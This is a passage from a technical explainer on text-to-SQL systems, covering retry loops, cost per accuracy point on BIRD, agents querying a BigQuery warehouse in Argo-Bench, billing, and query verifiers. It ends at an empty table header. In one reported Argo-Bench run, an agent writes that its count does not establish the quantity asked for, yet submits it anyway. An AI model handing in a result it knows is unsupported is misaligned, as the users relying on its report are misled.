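There are only ten medium and ten hard questions, so each one is worth ten percentage points of the score at its difficulty level. A score of 0.44 on ten questions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 70%. Running the test ten times doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because each run repeats the same questions and the newer models give nearly the same answers every time. The team's significance tests compare scores between runs, so they can show that one setup reliably beats another on these 52 questions, but not that it would on a different 52. The gain from retrying is more credible than most differences in the study because it appears for all thirteen models, although they all faced the same questions.

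The team also added background facts to the prompts by hand for each question that needed them, mainly dates and sky coordinates. ALeRCE stores dates as Modified Julian Dates, a running count of days, and the prompts included dates already converted to this format. An astronomer using a live assistant would have to provide these facts or rely on a tool. The team tested a date-conversion tool, and the pipeline's row scores mostly changed little, although without the retry, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.53 to 0.46 on hard questions. They did not test a tool for coordinates.

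Hand-supplied facts can also be wrong. In the paper's example, a question about supernovae from August 17 to 21, 2024 comes with the day numbers 60173 and 60177, which are the same dates in 2023. The number for August 17, 2024 is 60539. This could be a slip in the write-up that never affected the test. But a query with the wrong year would run without errors and return real supernovae, and if the reference query used the same numbers, it would score as correct.

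Finally, the system writes queries for PostgreSQL, but ALeRCE (2026) announced plans to switch off outside users' direct connections around October 2026. The replacement is a web service that accepts ADQL, an astronomers' dialect of SQL. In ADQL, `LIMIT 100` becomes `TOP 100`, and searches around a point in the sky use different functions. The column `ndet` is also renamed `n_det` in ALeRCE's new catalog. An assistant that used this service would need new prompts and reference queries. If ADQL is as hard for models to write as Druid and Teradata, the retry will have more errors to repair than in this test.

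## What the retry adds and what it costs on BIRD

The retry helped all thirteen models on the astronomy database, but that test had only 52 questions, and most of the best model's failures were timeouts. *Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used BIRD's 1,534 development questions to measure what each component of a text-to-SQL system adds and what it costs.

They reviewed 24 published systems, sorted the components into five kinds, and wrote one standard version of each common design, 17 in all. Three designs pick worked examples for the prompt, five trim the schema, three write the query, three choose among candidate queries, and three refine a finished query.

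### One change at a time

In the baseline, the model gets the question, BIRD's hint and the whole schema in one prompt and writes one query, which the system returns unchanged. For each test, Lin and colleagues replaced one component of this baseline and kept the other four fixed, which they call a single-swap protocol. Most published systems change several components at once and report one overall score, which doesn't show how much the repair step contributed. For designs that choose among candidates, the baseline generates five queries and returns the first.

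The four models range from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to GPT-5.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the only one that reasons at length before answering. None is among today's strongest models.

Lin and colleagues used McNemar's test to decide whether a gain is more than luck. The test compares two systems on the same questions, counting only those that exactly one system got right. If the change made no difference, those questions should split about evenly. In Beskorovainyi's study, for example, the largest Qwen model gained 27 questions when he added a retry and lost 7. The losses come from running the model twice, not from the retry. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 1,200 times. For Llama-3.3-70B the split was 44 to 29, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten. Lin and colleagues call a gain significant if this probability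 is below 5%.

They also calculated the price of each percentage point of accuracy:

cost per point = (cost with the design − cost of the baseline) / (accuracy with the design − accuracy of the baseline)

The costs are the model providers' fees for all 1,534 questions, at prices from 2 May 2026. They exclude waiting time and any database fees for running queries.

### Three ways to refine a query

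- Retry on failure: if the database reports an error or returns no rows, the model gets one chance to rewrite the query.
- Review without running: the model checks every query against a general list of common errors and gets no information from the database. This takes one extra call per question.
- Several roles: a "corrector" revises the query using what the database returned, a "verifier" reviews the revision, and the corrector may then revise once more. Both roles are calls to the same model, and a question can take up to three of them.

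The table gives accuracy, with the gain over the baseline in brackets.

| Design | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 49.74% | 56.32% | 59.84% | 61.28% |
| Retry on failure | 54.63% (+4.89) | 58.15% (+1.83) | 62.32% (+2.48) | 63.30% (+2.02) |
| Review without running | 51.83% (+2.09) | 56.58% (+0.26) | 60.95% (+1.11) | 62.06% (+0.78) |
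| Several roles | 53.26% (+3.52) | 59.97% (+3.65) | 63.04% (+3.19) | 64.02% (+2.74) |

Every gain is significant by McNemar's test except the 0.26 points from reviewing DeepSeek's queries. The next table lists the cost of each run, with the cost per point in brackets.

| Design | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | $0.39 | $0.55 | $1.04 | $7.31 |
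| Retry on failure | $0.47 ($0.016) | $0.62 ($0.040) | $1.10 ($0.026) | $7.91 ($0.297) |
| Review without running | $1.03 ($0.305) | $1.25 ($2.708) | $3.21 ($1.964) | $21.92 ($18.680) |
| Several roles | $1.37 ($0.276) | $1.88 ($0.365) | $4.28 ($1.016) | $28.58 ($7.769) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that retrying on failure is the only one of the 17 designs that helps all four models at consistently low cost. It adds 1.8 to 4.9 points for less than 30 cents a point, but most questions that were wrong stay wrong. GPT-5.4 gains 31 right answers but still gets 563 of the 1,534 questions wrong. Gemini still gets 578 wrong, DeepSeek 642 and GPT-4o-mini 696. Some of these answers are marked wrong because of errors in BIRD's own reference queries.

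Seven of the 17 designs raise accuracy significantly on all four models, so the conclusion is mainly about price. On GPT-5.4, one way of choosing worked examples raised accuracy more than the retry did (2.41 points against 2.02), but it cost an extra $2.31, compared with $0.60 for the retry.

Using several roles beat the retry on three models. On GPT-5.4, the roles got 11 more questions right than the retry for another $20.67, or about $1.88 per extra right answer. Each right answer that the retry added cost about 2 cents. On DeepSeek, which is much cheaper, the roles got 28 more questions right than the retry for another $1.26, which many users would pay. On GPT-4o-mini, they cost nearly three times as much as the retry and got 21 fewer questions right. Lin and colleagues tested each design only against the baseline, so the 11-question gap on GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

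Reviewing queries without running them was the weakest of the three designs. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that an error message gives the model new information, while a review prompt adds nothing the model could not have worked out the first time. Lee and Kim found the same ordering with GPT-OSS-120B, and a worse result for review. DIN-SQL's review step lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on queries from one query writer and by 1.6 on queries from another, while MAC-SQL's retry with the error message raised it by 1.8 and 1.4.

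### How many queries the retry reaches

Lin and colleagues do not report how many queries each model had to rewrite, but the token counts allow an estimate. With GPT-5.4, the retry added an average of 83 input tokens per question. A retry prompt repeats the question and schema, and the first prompt averaged 1,509 tokens, so about 5.5% of the questions, or 84, triggered a retry. The net gain of 31 right answers equals 37% of those 84. If 84 queries were retried, at least 510 of GPT-5.4's 594 wrong queries ran, returned rows and never triggered a retry. By the same estimate, about 9% of DeepSeek's queries and 16% of GPT-4o-mini's triggered one.

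The estimate doesn't work for Gemini. Its retries added 29 input tokens per question, enough for only about 27 retry prompts of average length, but they produced 38 more right answers. The published cost for Gemini is therefore probably too low. Even at GPT-4o-mini's retry rate, however, Gemini's price per point would stay under ten cents.

The published margins of error also look too small for some designs. Their width depends on how many questions switched between right and wrong, so the margin can be used to calculate that number. When several model calls trimmed the schema for DeepSeek, the margin implies that about five of 1,534 questions switched. When Beskorovainyi trimmed schemas by matching words, 110 to 173 questions switched, depending on the model. If the true numbers are closer to his, small gains that passed McNemar's test, such as the 0.78 points from reviewing GPT-5.4's queries,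 could be noise. The retry result is more reliable because the retry leaves most queries unchanged.

### Other models and fuller systems

Lin and colleagues then added the retry to five more models without adjusting anything, and accuracy rose by 1.24 to 2.61 points on each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 62.71% to 65.25% for an extra $1.03. Jain and Shrivastava's loop, whose feedback goes beyond error messages, raised the same model's accuracy by about seven points. The two studies used different prompts, but error messages and empty results probably account for well under half of that gain.

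The number of tokens the retry uses per additional right answer depends heavily on how much text each call carries. With GPT-4o-mini in the plain setup, it used about 5,400 tokens, and with Beskorovainyi's largest Qwen model about 3,000. When Lee and Kim added MAC-SQL's retry to DAIL-SQL, which puts worked examples in its prompt, it used about 140,000 tokens per additional right answer. When they added it to OpenSearch-SQL, which splits the work among several agents, it used about 3.1 million.

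The retry's gain can overlap with gains from other components. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step before writing the query gained 4.24 points and the retry gained 4.89, but together they gained 7.10, about two points less than the sum. Reasoning first probably leaves fewer failed queries for the retry to repair. On the other three models, the combined gain was almost exactly the sum of the two.

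In a system with many candidate queries, repair matters even less. *Agentar-Scale-SQL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) generated 17 candidates per question, repaired them and chose one by tournament. It scored 74.90% on BIRD's development set and 74.38% without the repair stage, a difference of eight questions. The loss was presumably small because another candidate could usually replace a broken one.

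Generating several candidate queries costs more than repairing one. Lin and colleagues also had each model write five queries and returned the most common result. This cost about five times as much as the baseline and scored below the retry on all four models. With GPT-5.4, voting scored 62.71% and cost $35.86, while the retry scored 63.30% and cost $7.91. Beskorovainyi combined five samples with the retry, which used roughly five times as many tokens and changed accuracy by about a tenth of a point.

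Choosing a better-priced model can matter more than adding the retry. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the retry scored higher than GPT-5.4 without it, at 15% of the cost.

### Bosch's verification step

A retry loop can also cover queries that run, by showing the model the result and asking whether the query needs more work. *Rethinking Agentic Workflows* (Guo, Patel and colleagues at Bosch, 2025) tested this as one of six workflows on a 500-question subset of BIRD. All six already retry after an error or an empty result, so the comparison measures what the extra step adds to an ordinary loop.

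The simplest workflow prompts the model to think step by step. Two others tell it to divide the question into smaller ones, one with three worked examples and one without. The remaining three extend the version with examples. One writes five queries and takes a majority vote, one looks up relevant columns and values first, and one adds the verification step, in which another model call examines the result and may send the query back.

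In the main text, Guo and colleagues write that verification gave the most consistent gains of the more complex workflows. They base this on Soft-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for results that resemble the right answer. Their appendix gives different Soft-F1 scores for the same step, along with execution accuracy and time. Each cell below shows the three-example workflow before and after adding verification.

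| Model | Soft-F1, main text | Soft-F1, appendix | Execution accuracy, appendix | Seconds per question, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 62.58 → 63.63 | 62.58 → 63.24 | 59.8% → 59.2% | 4.12 → 10.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.12 → 68.44 | 68.12 → 68.28 | 65.0% → 64.8% | 14.61 → 20.02 |
| GPT-4o | 64.44 → 64.95 | 64.44 → 60.68 | 60.0% → 56.6% | 18.08 → 28.16 |
| o4-mini | 65.53 → 65.53 | 65.53 → 63.56 | 61.4% → 59.4% | 17.12 → 26.68 |

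In the appendix, execution accuracy fell after verification for all four models. Out of 500 questions, the two Gemini models lost three and one, which is too small a drop to be meaningful, while GPT-4o lost 17 and o4-mini lost 10. The text and appendix agree on the scores before verification but disagree on every score after it, so the two sets of results probably come from different runs or different versions of the verification step. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

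The study therefore doesn't establish that verification improves or harms answers. Even in the favourable set of scores, which lacks execution accuracy, no gain exceeds 1.05 points of Soft-F1, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether the differences exceed chance. The clearest result is that verification added 5 to 10 seconds per question for every model, though the researchers warn that network delays and server load affect their timings. They also found that wrong answers took 19.58% longer to produce than right ones.

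### Further rounds

Lin and colleagues allowed one retry, and many systems allow more. In *LitE-SQL*, Piao, Lee and Park (2025) trained a small Qwen model to repair queries from error messages and measured accuracy after each round. On BIRD, accuracy rose most in the first round and less in each later round.

The pattern also holds for SPARQL, a query language for databases that store facts as a network of linked items. In *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026), three rounds gave 95% to 96% of the improvement from ten rounds, and nothing changed after the fifth.

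A loop can repair every query that fails validation and still leave wrong answers. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an assistant for Chicago's crime database, tested on 96 questions. Across the tests, 160 first queries failed validation, and the loop got all of them to run. Four to six questions per run still returned wrong results, mostly because the question was ambiguous and the model interpreted it differently than expected. With the better prompts, only 1.1% of first queries failed validation, so the loop had little to repair.

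### The limit of blind retrying

A simple model gives a rough ceiling for a loop that stops at the first query that runs. Suppose every attempt is independent of the others. Each one runs with probability v and is correct with probability c, and since a correct query always runs, c is at most v. The first attempt is correct with probability c. The second matters only if the first fails to run, so it adds (1 − v)·c, and the third adds (1 − v)²·c. With no limit on the number of attempts, accuracy is

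c + (1 − v)c + (1 − v)²c + … = c / v,

and the average number of calls is 1/v. If 95% of queries run and 60% are correct, the loop reaches 0.60/0.95 = 63.2% with 1.05 calls per question.

The ratio c/v is also the share of running queries that are correct at the first attempt, so blind retrying gives the failed queries the same success rate as the rest. In this model, later rounds add little because the first retry supplies a fraction v of the total possible gain from retries, or 3.00 of the 3.16 points in this example.

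Beskorovainyi's results can test the formula. The middle column gives the gain the formula implies from each model's first attempts, and the last column gives the gain he measured.

| Model | First queries that ran | Gain from the formula, in points | Measured gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 59.5% | 17.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 12.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 78.7% | 11.5 | 2.3 |
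| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 90.4% | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 92.4% | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.8% | 3.0 | 1.4 |

He allowed only two retries, which would lower the formula's predicted gain by about three points for CodeLlama and by almost nothing for the strongest models. The measured gains are still only a fifth to just under half of what the formula predicts. Real retries are not independent draws, for two reasons.

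Questions differ in difficulty, so the gain from retrying depends on which ones produce the failed queries. Take 1,000 questions with v = 0.95 and c = 0.60. Suppose that on 900 of them every query runs and 600 are right, while the other 100 are so hard that half of the queries fail and the ones that run are always wrong. Retrying until every query runs then adds nothing, and accuracy stays at 60%. Now suppose instead that those 100 questions are easy, and the model gets a function name wrong half the time but is right whenever its query runs. The first attempt is then right on 50 of them and on 550 of the other 900. Retrying gets the other 50 right and raises accuracy to 65%, above the formula's 63.2%. In both cases the loop needs 1.10 calls per question instead of 1.05, because the failures cluster on the same questions.

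Beskorovainyi's figures look more like the first case. Questions that lead a model to invent a column are probably hard for it, so a query that runs only after a retry is more likely to be wrong than an ordinary one.

Retries on a question also tend to repeat a mistake, because the same model works from nearly the same prompt, often with the randomness turned off. But if the error message points directly to the right repair, a retry can do better than a fresh attempt.

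Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write queries for Snowflake, a cloud database with strict rules about quoting names, on 113 questions that are much harder than BIRD's. After an average of 2.79 repair rounds per query, 96.24% of the queries were valid, but only 61.95% were correct. That means 64.4% of the valid queries were correct, so by the formula, further retries on the invalid queries could add only about 2.4 points to accuracy.

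Chen and colleagues then put 11 short rules about Snowflake's syntax into every prompt, along with hints about the data. One rule was to put every name in double quotes exactly as the database stores it. The average number of repair rounds fell from 2.79 to 0.12, and every query ended up valid. Most of the repair rounds had evidently gone to fixing a few mistakes that the model repeated on each new question. Accuracy rose to 79.42%, but they had derived the hints from the answers to the same 113 questions, and the gains were smaller on other questions.

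## Agents that query a data warehouse billed by the byte

Lin and colleagues left database fees out of their cost figures, which makes little difference on databases as small as BIRD's. Many companies keep their records in a data warehouse, a database designed for analysing very large amounts of data and usually rented from a cloud provider. Running a query there can cost more than having a model write it.

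Google's data warehouse, BigQuery, charges by default for the data each query reads, at a list price of $6.25 per tebibyte (1,024 gibibytes, or GiB). According to Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing*, BigQuery charges for the columns a query uses, even if the query returns only a few rows. A query that returns an error costs nothing.

So errors that a retry loop can detect cost only the model's fee, while silent errors are billed at the full price of the query. If the shop's tables had billions of rows, the warehouse would still charge nothing for the query with the invented column `region`. The query that counts orders instead of customers reads the same columns as the correct one, so the manager would pay as much for the wrong answer, 4, as for the right one, 2. Cancelled queries can also cost as much as finished ones, so cutting off slow queries might not reduce the bill.

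### Argo-Bench

An agent is a model that works in steps, choosing a tool at each step and reading the result. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a BigQuery warehouse and lets them run as many queries as they like. The warehouse contains data from a simulated food delivery platform in New York, with 81 million orders, 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The simulator also holds facts that are not in the warehouse, such as which couriers steal orders, and the grader uses them to score the agents.

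The 210 tasks include forecasting courier pay, closing fraudulent accounts, cutting a bonus budget and rebuilding the tables behind a finance dashboard. The agent can list tables, look up their columns, and run SQL and Python. It has up to 500 model calls and four hours, and each query can read at most 20 GiB. It submits a decision or a result rather than a query.

Each task has a score out of 100, and a task counts as solved at 95 or more. A dashboard table scores 100 if every value is right and 0 otherwise. For closing accounts, the usual score is

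100 · (1 − cost / min(cost of closing none, cost of closing all)),

with a floor of 0. The cost includes fraud that the agent missed, profit lost from honest people it removed, and a small fee for each review. In one task, leaving every dishonest courier in place would cost $34,077, and removing one honest courier typically costs $384 in lost profit, so each such mistake takes about 1.1% off the courier part of the score.

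Unlike a fixed retry loop, an agent sees the results of queries that ran and can write a second query to test the first. But it decides whether to do that and when to stop.

Here are the results for each model at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean score | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 59.5 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6% | 51.8 | 77 |
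| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 51.8 | 23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | 49.5 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.6% | 36.8 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.6% | 25.4 | 125 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 17.1% | 24.4 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 26.2 | 197 |
| Kimi K3 | 14.3% | 28.4 | 85 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 13.8% | 20.7 | 250 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 12.4% | 21.2 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5% | 17.3 | 55 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7.6% | 15.0 | 39 |
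| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.4% | 5.5 | 31 |

Each model attempted each task once at each effort level, and the margin of error on the share solved is up to about eight percentage points. Models that made more calls did not reliably solve more tasks. Muse Spark made three times as many calls as Opus and solved fewer than half as many tasks.

### Failures in which every query ran

Many of the failing agents that Tomitsuka and colleagues studied used sound methods on the wrong record, measured the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong goal. None of the failures they analyse in detail came from a query that the database rejected.

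In one dashboard task, the model has to work out whether discount offers paid off, separately for members of the platform's subscription scheme and for other customers. When a member's card is declined, the benefits continue for only seven days, but the contract stays in the database until it is cancelled about three weeks after the decline. In 24 of the 47 runs (one for each model at each effort level), the model worked out membership from the contract dates and so counted people who had already lost their benefits. In seven of those 24, every other figure was right to within a few dollars. The model published the right table in only three of the 47 runs.

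GPT-6.1 Sol's successful run also started from the contract dates. It then compared its list of members with the orders on which the platform had applied a member benefit. On one day, 1,057 orders from customers on the list had no benefit. A fixed loop would have accepted this list because the query ran. The agent instead rebuilt the list from the billing history, then found orders with a benefit from customers missing from the list, because it had left out the seven days. It rebuilt the list again, which left seven mismatches.

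An agent that is free to check its work can still get the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at a lower effort setting, made much the same comparison and found 1,363 mismatches. It then tried two wrong rules and kept the one that fitted slightly worse.

In another task, the agent has to count the location reports that the couriers' app sent each month. Idle couriers' phones report every half hour, but the warehouse keeps only the hourly reports. Of 47 runs, 46 got all twelve months wrong, and 29 of them returned exactly the number of reports stored for January. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted it anyway.

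Misunderstanding the goal can do more damage than miscounting. In one task, models had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses. The platform pays these bonuses to avoid more expensive surge pay, but GPT-6 Astra cut them where they added the fewest courier hours. Its plan met the budget but would have lost $86,281, while an equal cut everywhere would have saved about $402,000. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out what the bonuses were for and saved $3.09 million. When the prompt stated the purpose of the bonuses and mentioned that the data included a randomized test, the average score over all 47 settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. Some of these failures are therefore partly the prompt's fault, and many questions from real managers have the same problem.

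The dashboard tasks also include a validate-and-retry loop. Before accepting a table, the filing tool checks its columns, data types and layout, lists every problem and lets the agent try again. Of 1,879 graded tables, 1,750 passed this check, but only 579 of those were correct. If the other 129 had passed and been correct at the same rate, there would have been about 43 more correct tables, raising the share of correct tables by 2.3 percentage points.

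### The second bill

Across all 9,869 graded runs, the agents' queries read 986 tebibytes. At the list price, those queries cost $6,160, which was 30% of the total after adding $14,502 in model fees. An average run read about 100 GiB, equivalent to 12% of the warehouse.

In the next table, the fourth column shows the share of warehouse spending that went to tasks scoring below 5 out of 100. The last column shows the cost per solved task, counting both bills for all 210 tasks.

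| Model | Model fees per task | Warehouse fees per task | Warehouse money on tasks scoring below 5 | Both bills per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.71 | $0.82 | 9% | $16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.71 | $0.61 | 15% | $12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.49 | $0.60 | 22% | $4 |
| Kimi K3 | $4.52 | $0.83 | 56% | $37 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.42 | $1.31 | 47% | $10 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $4.89 | $1.63 | 57% | $47 |
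| GPT-6 Luna | $0.06 | $0.65 | 69% | $9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.20 | $0.25 | 84% | $32 |

Tomitsuka and colleagues label the fourth column "unsolved", but it covers only near-total failures. Opus 5.5 missed the pass mark on 65% of tasks. It spent 56% of its warehouse budget on tasks it solved and 9% on near-total failures, which leaves about 35% for tasks it got partly right. Kimi K3 spent almost as much per task on the warehouse as Opus, but a much larger share went to near-total failures.

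The warehouse bill narrows the cost gap between cheap and expensive models. GPT-6 Luna costs 6 cents per task in model fees, but the warehouse adds 65 cents. Haiku 4.5 has the smallest total bill per task, but it solved only three tasks, so it costs twice as much as Opus per solved task. Luna is still cheaper than Opus per solved task, but it solved 16 tasks while Opus solved 73, and the cost per solved task doesn't account for how hard those tasks were.

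### The cost of a valid answer

Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, propose three scores that combine the price of writing a query with the price of running it. They tested agents on Spark SQL, an engine that spreads large queries over many machines. The first score, VES*, averages this product over N questions:

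VES* = (1/N) · Σ 1(Vᵢ, V̂ᵢ) · P(Sᵢ, Ŝᵢ) · T_gold / T_e2e.

- 1(Vᵢ, V̂ᵢ) is 1 if the result V̂ᵢ contains the expected result Vᵢ, and 0 otherwise.
- P(Sᵢ, Ŝᵢ) is the share of the returned columns Ŝᵢ that belong to the expected columns Sᵢ.
- T_gold is the running time of the reference query, and T_e2e is the time for the whole process, including the model's work.

Suppose a question asks for a year, and the agent returns the right year with one unnecessary column. If the reference query takes half a second and the agent's takes ten, the term is 1 · 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.025. Execution accuracy would score this answer 0. Eizaguirre and colleagues count it as usable because the user can drop the extra column, whereas rerunning a large query costs money. In their test on BIRD questions, 627 of the 1,730 errors they labelled by hand were extra columns.

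The second score, VCES, divides each term by C_e2e, the dollar cost of the whole process. The third is the expected cost per valid query:

CVQ = C_e2e / p,

where p is the share of attempts that give a valid result. If a system retries until it succeeds, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average.

On the first query of TPC-H, the test database that the Oracle system also used, Claude Opus 4.5 translated the question correctly every time, while GPT-5.2's published scores imply a success rate of 60%. The cost per attempt in the table is CVQ multiplied by p.

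| Size of the data | GPT-5.2, per attempt | Opus 4.5, per attempt | GPT-5.2, per valid query | Opus 4.5, per valid query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 10 GB | $0.060 | $0.116 | $0.101 | $0.116 |
| about 100 GB | $0.111 | $0.170 | $0.185 | $0.170 |
| about 1,000 GB | $0.566 | $0.620 | $0.944 | $0.620 |

GPT-5.2 is cheaper per attempt at every data size. On small data it is also cheaper per valid query, because most of the cost is model fees. On large data, most of the cost with either model is running the query, and GPT-5.2 needs more runs for each valid result.

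The gap is wider on query 21, which is harder. On the largest data, GPT-5.2 costs $4.48 per valid result and Opus costs $1.50. The GPT-5.2 figure is less reliable because the published tables give the model a 20% success rate on this query but a VES* of zero, and both can't be right. The accuracy figures also rest on only ten translations of each question.

The point at which a cheap model becomes the expensive choice follows from the formula. Let t be the model's fee and s the fee for running a query. The cost per valid query is (t + s)/p, so models A and B cost the same when

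s = (t_B · p_A − t_A · p_B) / (p_B − p_A).

If model A costs 1 cent per query and is right 60% of the time, and model B costs 10 cents and is right 90% of the time, they cost the same per right answer when each query's scan costs 17 cents. At BigQuery's price, that buys about 28 GiB. Model A costs less per right answer when queries read less than that, and model B costs less when they read more.

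CVQ describes a system that can recognise a wrong answer, which an ordinary retry loop can't do. It is still useful without retries because it equals total spending divided by the number of right answers, but it leaves out the cost of acting on wrong ones.

Eizaguirre and colleagues stopped their agent after its first full query, because an agent that is free to correct and rerun queries can run up a large bill. Before that query, the model reviewed its own syntax in a separate step, which took 42% to 72% of the total time on the BIRD questions.

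### Correct queries that read too much

Queries that return the right answer can still read more data than necessary. Deochake and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Cost Trade-offs of Reasoning and Non-Reasoning Large Language Models...*, had six models answer 30 questions about a 230 GB copy of Stack Overflow's data on BigQuery. Five models got every question right and GPT-5.1 missed one. GPT-5.1's queries read 6.0 GB on average, compared with 1.8 GB for Claude Opus 4.5's.

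A few very large queries account for most of the difference, as the medians were all between 1.2 and 1.6 GB. When asked for the questions posted by high-reputation users, GPT-5.1 selected every column, including the full text of the posts, and read 36.6 GB. Other queries omitted the date condition that would have let BigQuery skip most of a table partitioned by date. Running time was a poor predictor of cost, with a correlation of only 0.16. BigQuery can spread a wasteful query over many machines and finish it quickly.

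### Testing a query without a full scan

A system can catch some errors, and some waste, before it pays for a query.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | syntax errors, missing tables and columns, the amount of data the query will read | anything that depends on the values in the tables |
| Byte limit | a missing date condition, unnecessary large columns | wrong queries that read little |
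| Query plan | a full read of a large table, a join without a condition | a wrong but efficient query |
| Table preview | how the table stores its values, such as "TX" or "Texas" | errors in the query itself |
| Query on a sample | errors that occur while the query runs, implausible formats, some empty results | wrong totals, rare values |

A BigQuery dry run validates a query and estimates the bytes it would read, without running it. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* gives an example message that a named table was not found, which is the kind of feedback a retry loop uses. A dry run can therefore replace a separate syntax and schema check. A dry run would pass the shop's `COUNT(*)` query.

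A byte limit uses the same estimate. If the estimate exceeds the limit, BigQuery rejects the query free of charge, and the error message includes the number of bytes the query needs. A model can then add a date condition or drop a column. The limit can also block correct queries. On clustered tables, which BigQuery sorts into blocks by chosen columns, the estimate is an upper bound, so BigQuery may reject a query that would have stayed under the limit. In Deochake and Mukhopadhyay's test, a 5 GB limit would have stopped four of GPT-5.1's queries and at least one from every other model, so some questions may need a lot of data. The reference solution for one Argo-Bench dashboard has to split a query in two to stay under the 20 GiB limit. If a model responded to a rejection on such a question by narrowing the dates, its query would cost less but return a wrong answer.

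A query plan lists the steps the database would take to run a query. PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` shows the join order and the estimated number of rows at each step. Forgetting the join condition between the shop's two tables would pair every customer with every order. That would produce only 24 rows here, but with millions of orders the estimate would be enormous. Eizaguirre and colleagues suggest combining plans with records of past queries to predict a new query's cost, but they haven't tested this.

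BigQuery lets users preview a table for free without running a query, but a model will often write `SELECT * FROM orders LIMIT 10` to look at a few rows. On a table without clustering, BigQuery reads the entire table and bills for it, because `LIMIT` limits only the rows returned.

Google Cloud's *Table sampling* explains that `TABLESAMPLE` reads only a share of a table's storage blocks, while a condition such as `WHERE rand() < 0.1` reads the whole table and then discards most of the rows. Sampling can also make a correct query look wrong. If a query joins two tables and takes a tenth of each, only about 1% of the matching pairs survive, so a query for a small group of customers may well return nothing.

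All of these tests apply to one query at a time, and an agent may run hundreds. In Argo-Bench, a query at the 20 GiB limit costs about 12 cents, but one Muse Spark run cost $11.36 in warehouse fees, the price of more than 90 such queries. BigQuery's daily quotas for each user or project limit the total, but once an agent reaches the quota, BigQuery blocks its good queries too.

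## Checking whether the query answers the question

A verifier compares a query with the user's question, which none of the tests in the last section does. It takes the question, the query and the schema, and accepts or rejects the query without access to the right answer.

In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) tested how well different checks separate right queries from wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and Richardson scored the most frequent one. Results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right query scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Checking whether the query ran and returned rows had an AUROC of 0.500, probably because taking the most frequent of eight queries had already removed most of the ones that fail to run. Having a model judge whether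 the query matched the question reached 0.72 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.78 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Three verifiers

*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of judging whether a query answers the question. The researchers, who work at Google, ran all three with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. None of the three needs access to the real database.

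The simplest check is a direct critique, in which the model gets the question, the schema and the query in one prompt and replies that the query is correct or incorrect. Many published systems already rely on this check, so Alrashed and colleagues use it as the baseline.

The round-trip verifier translates the query back into a question. One model call receives the query and the schema and writes the question that the query would answer. It doesn't receive the user's question, which it might otherwise repeat regardless of what the query computes. Another call compares the two questions and scores the match from 1 to 5, and the verifier accepts a 4 or a 5. For the shop's `COUNT(*)` query, the first call should write something like "How many orders did customers in Texas place in November 2026?" The manager asked how many customers ordered, so the score should be low.

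The synthetic-execution verifier tests the query as a programmer tests a function, on a small case with a known answer:

1. The model reads the question and invents a plausible answer, such as 2.
2. It invents a tiny database in which 2 is the right answer.
3. A database engine runs the query on the invented tables.
4. The verifier rejects the query if the result isn't 2.

Suppose the invented tables contain two Texan customers, one who ordered once in November and one who ordered twice. The `COUNT(*)` query returns 3 instead of 2 and fails the test. If each customer ordered once, the same wrong query returns 2 and passes, so whether the test catches the error depends on the rows the model generates. Alrashed and colleagues prompt for several test cases and for awkward values such as duplicates and empty entries. They avoid real rows because a random sample of a large table is often irrelevant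 to the question.

The verifiers were tested on queries that a published text-to-SQL system wrote for the questions in BIRD's development set, Spider and a smaller benchmark called KaggleDBQA. Each query was labelled right or wrong by execution accuracy. A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right queries it rejects.

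| Verifier | False acceptance | False rejection | Model calls | Seconds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
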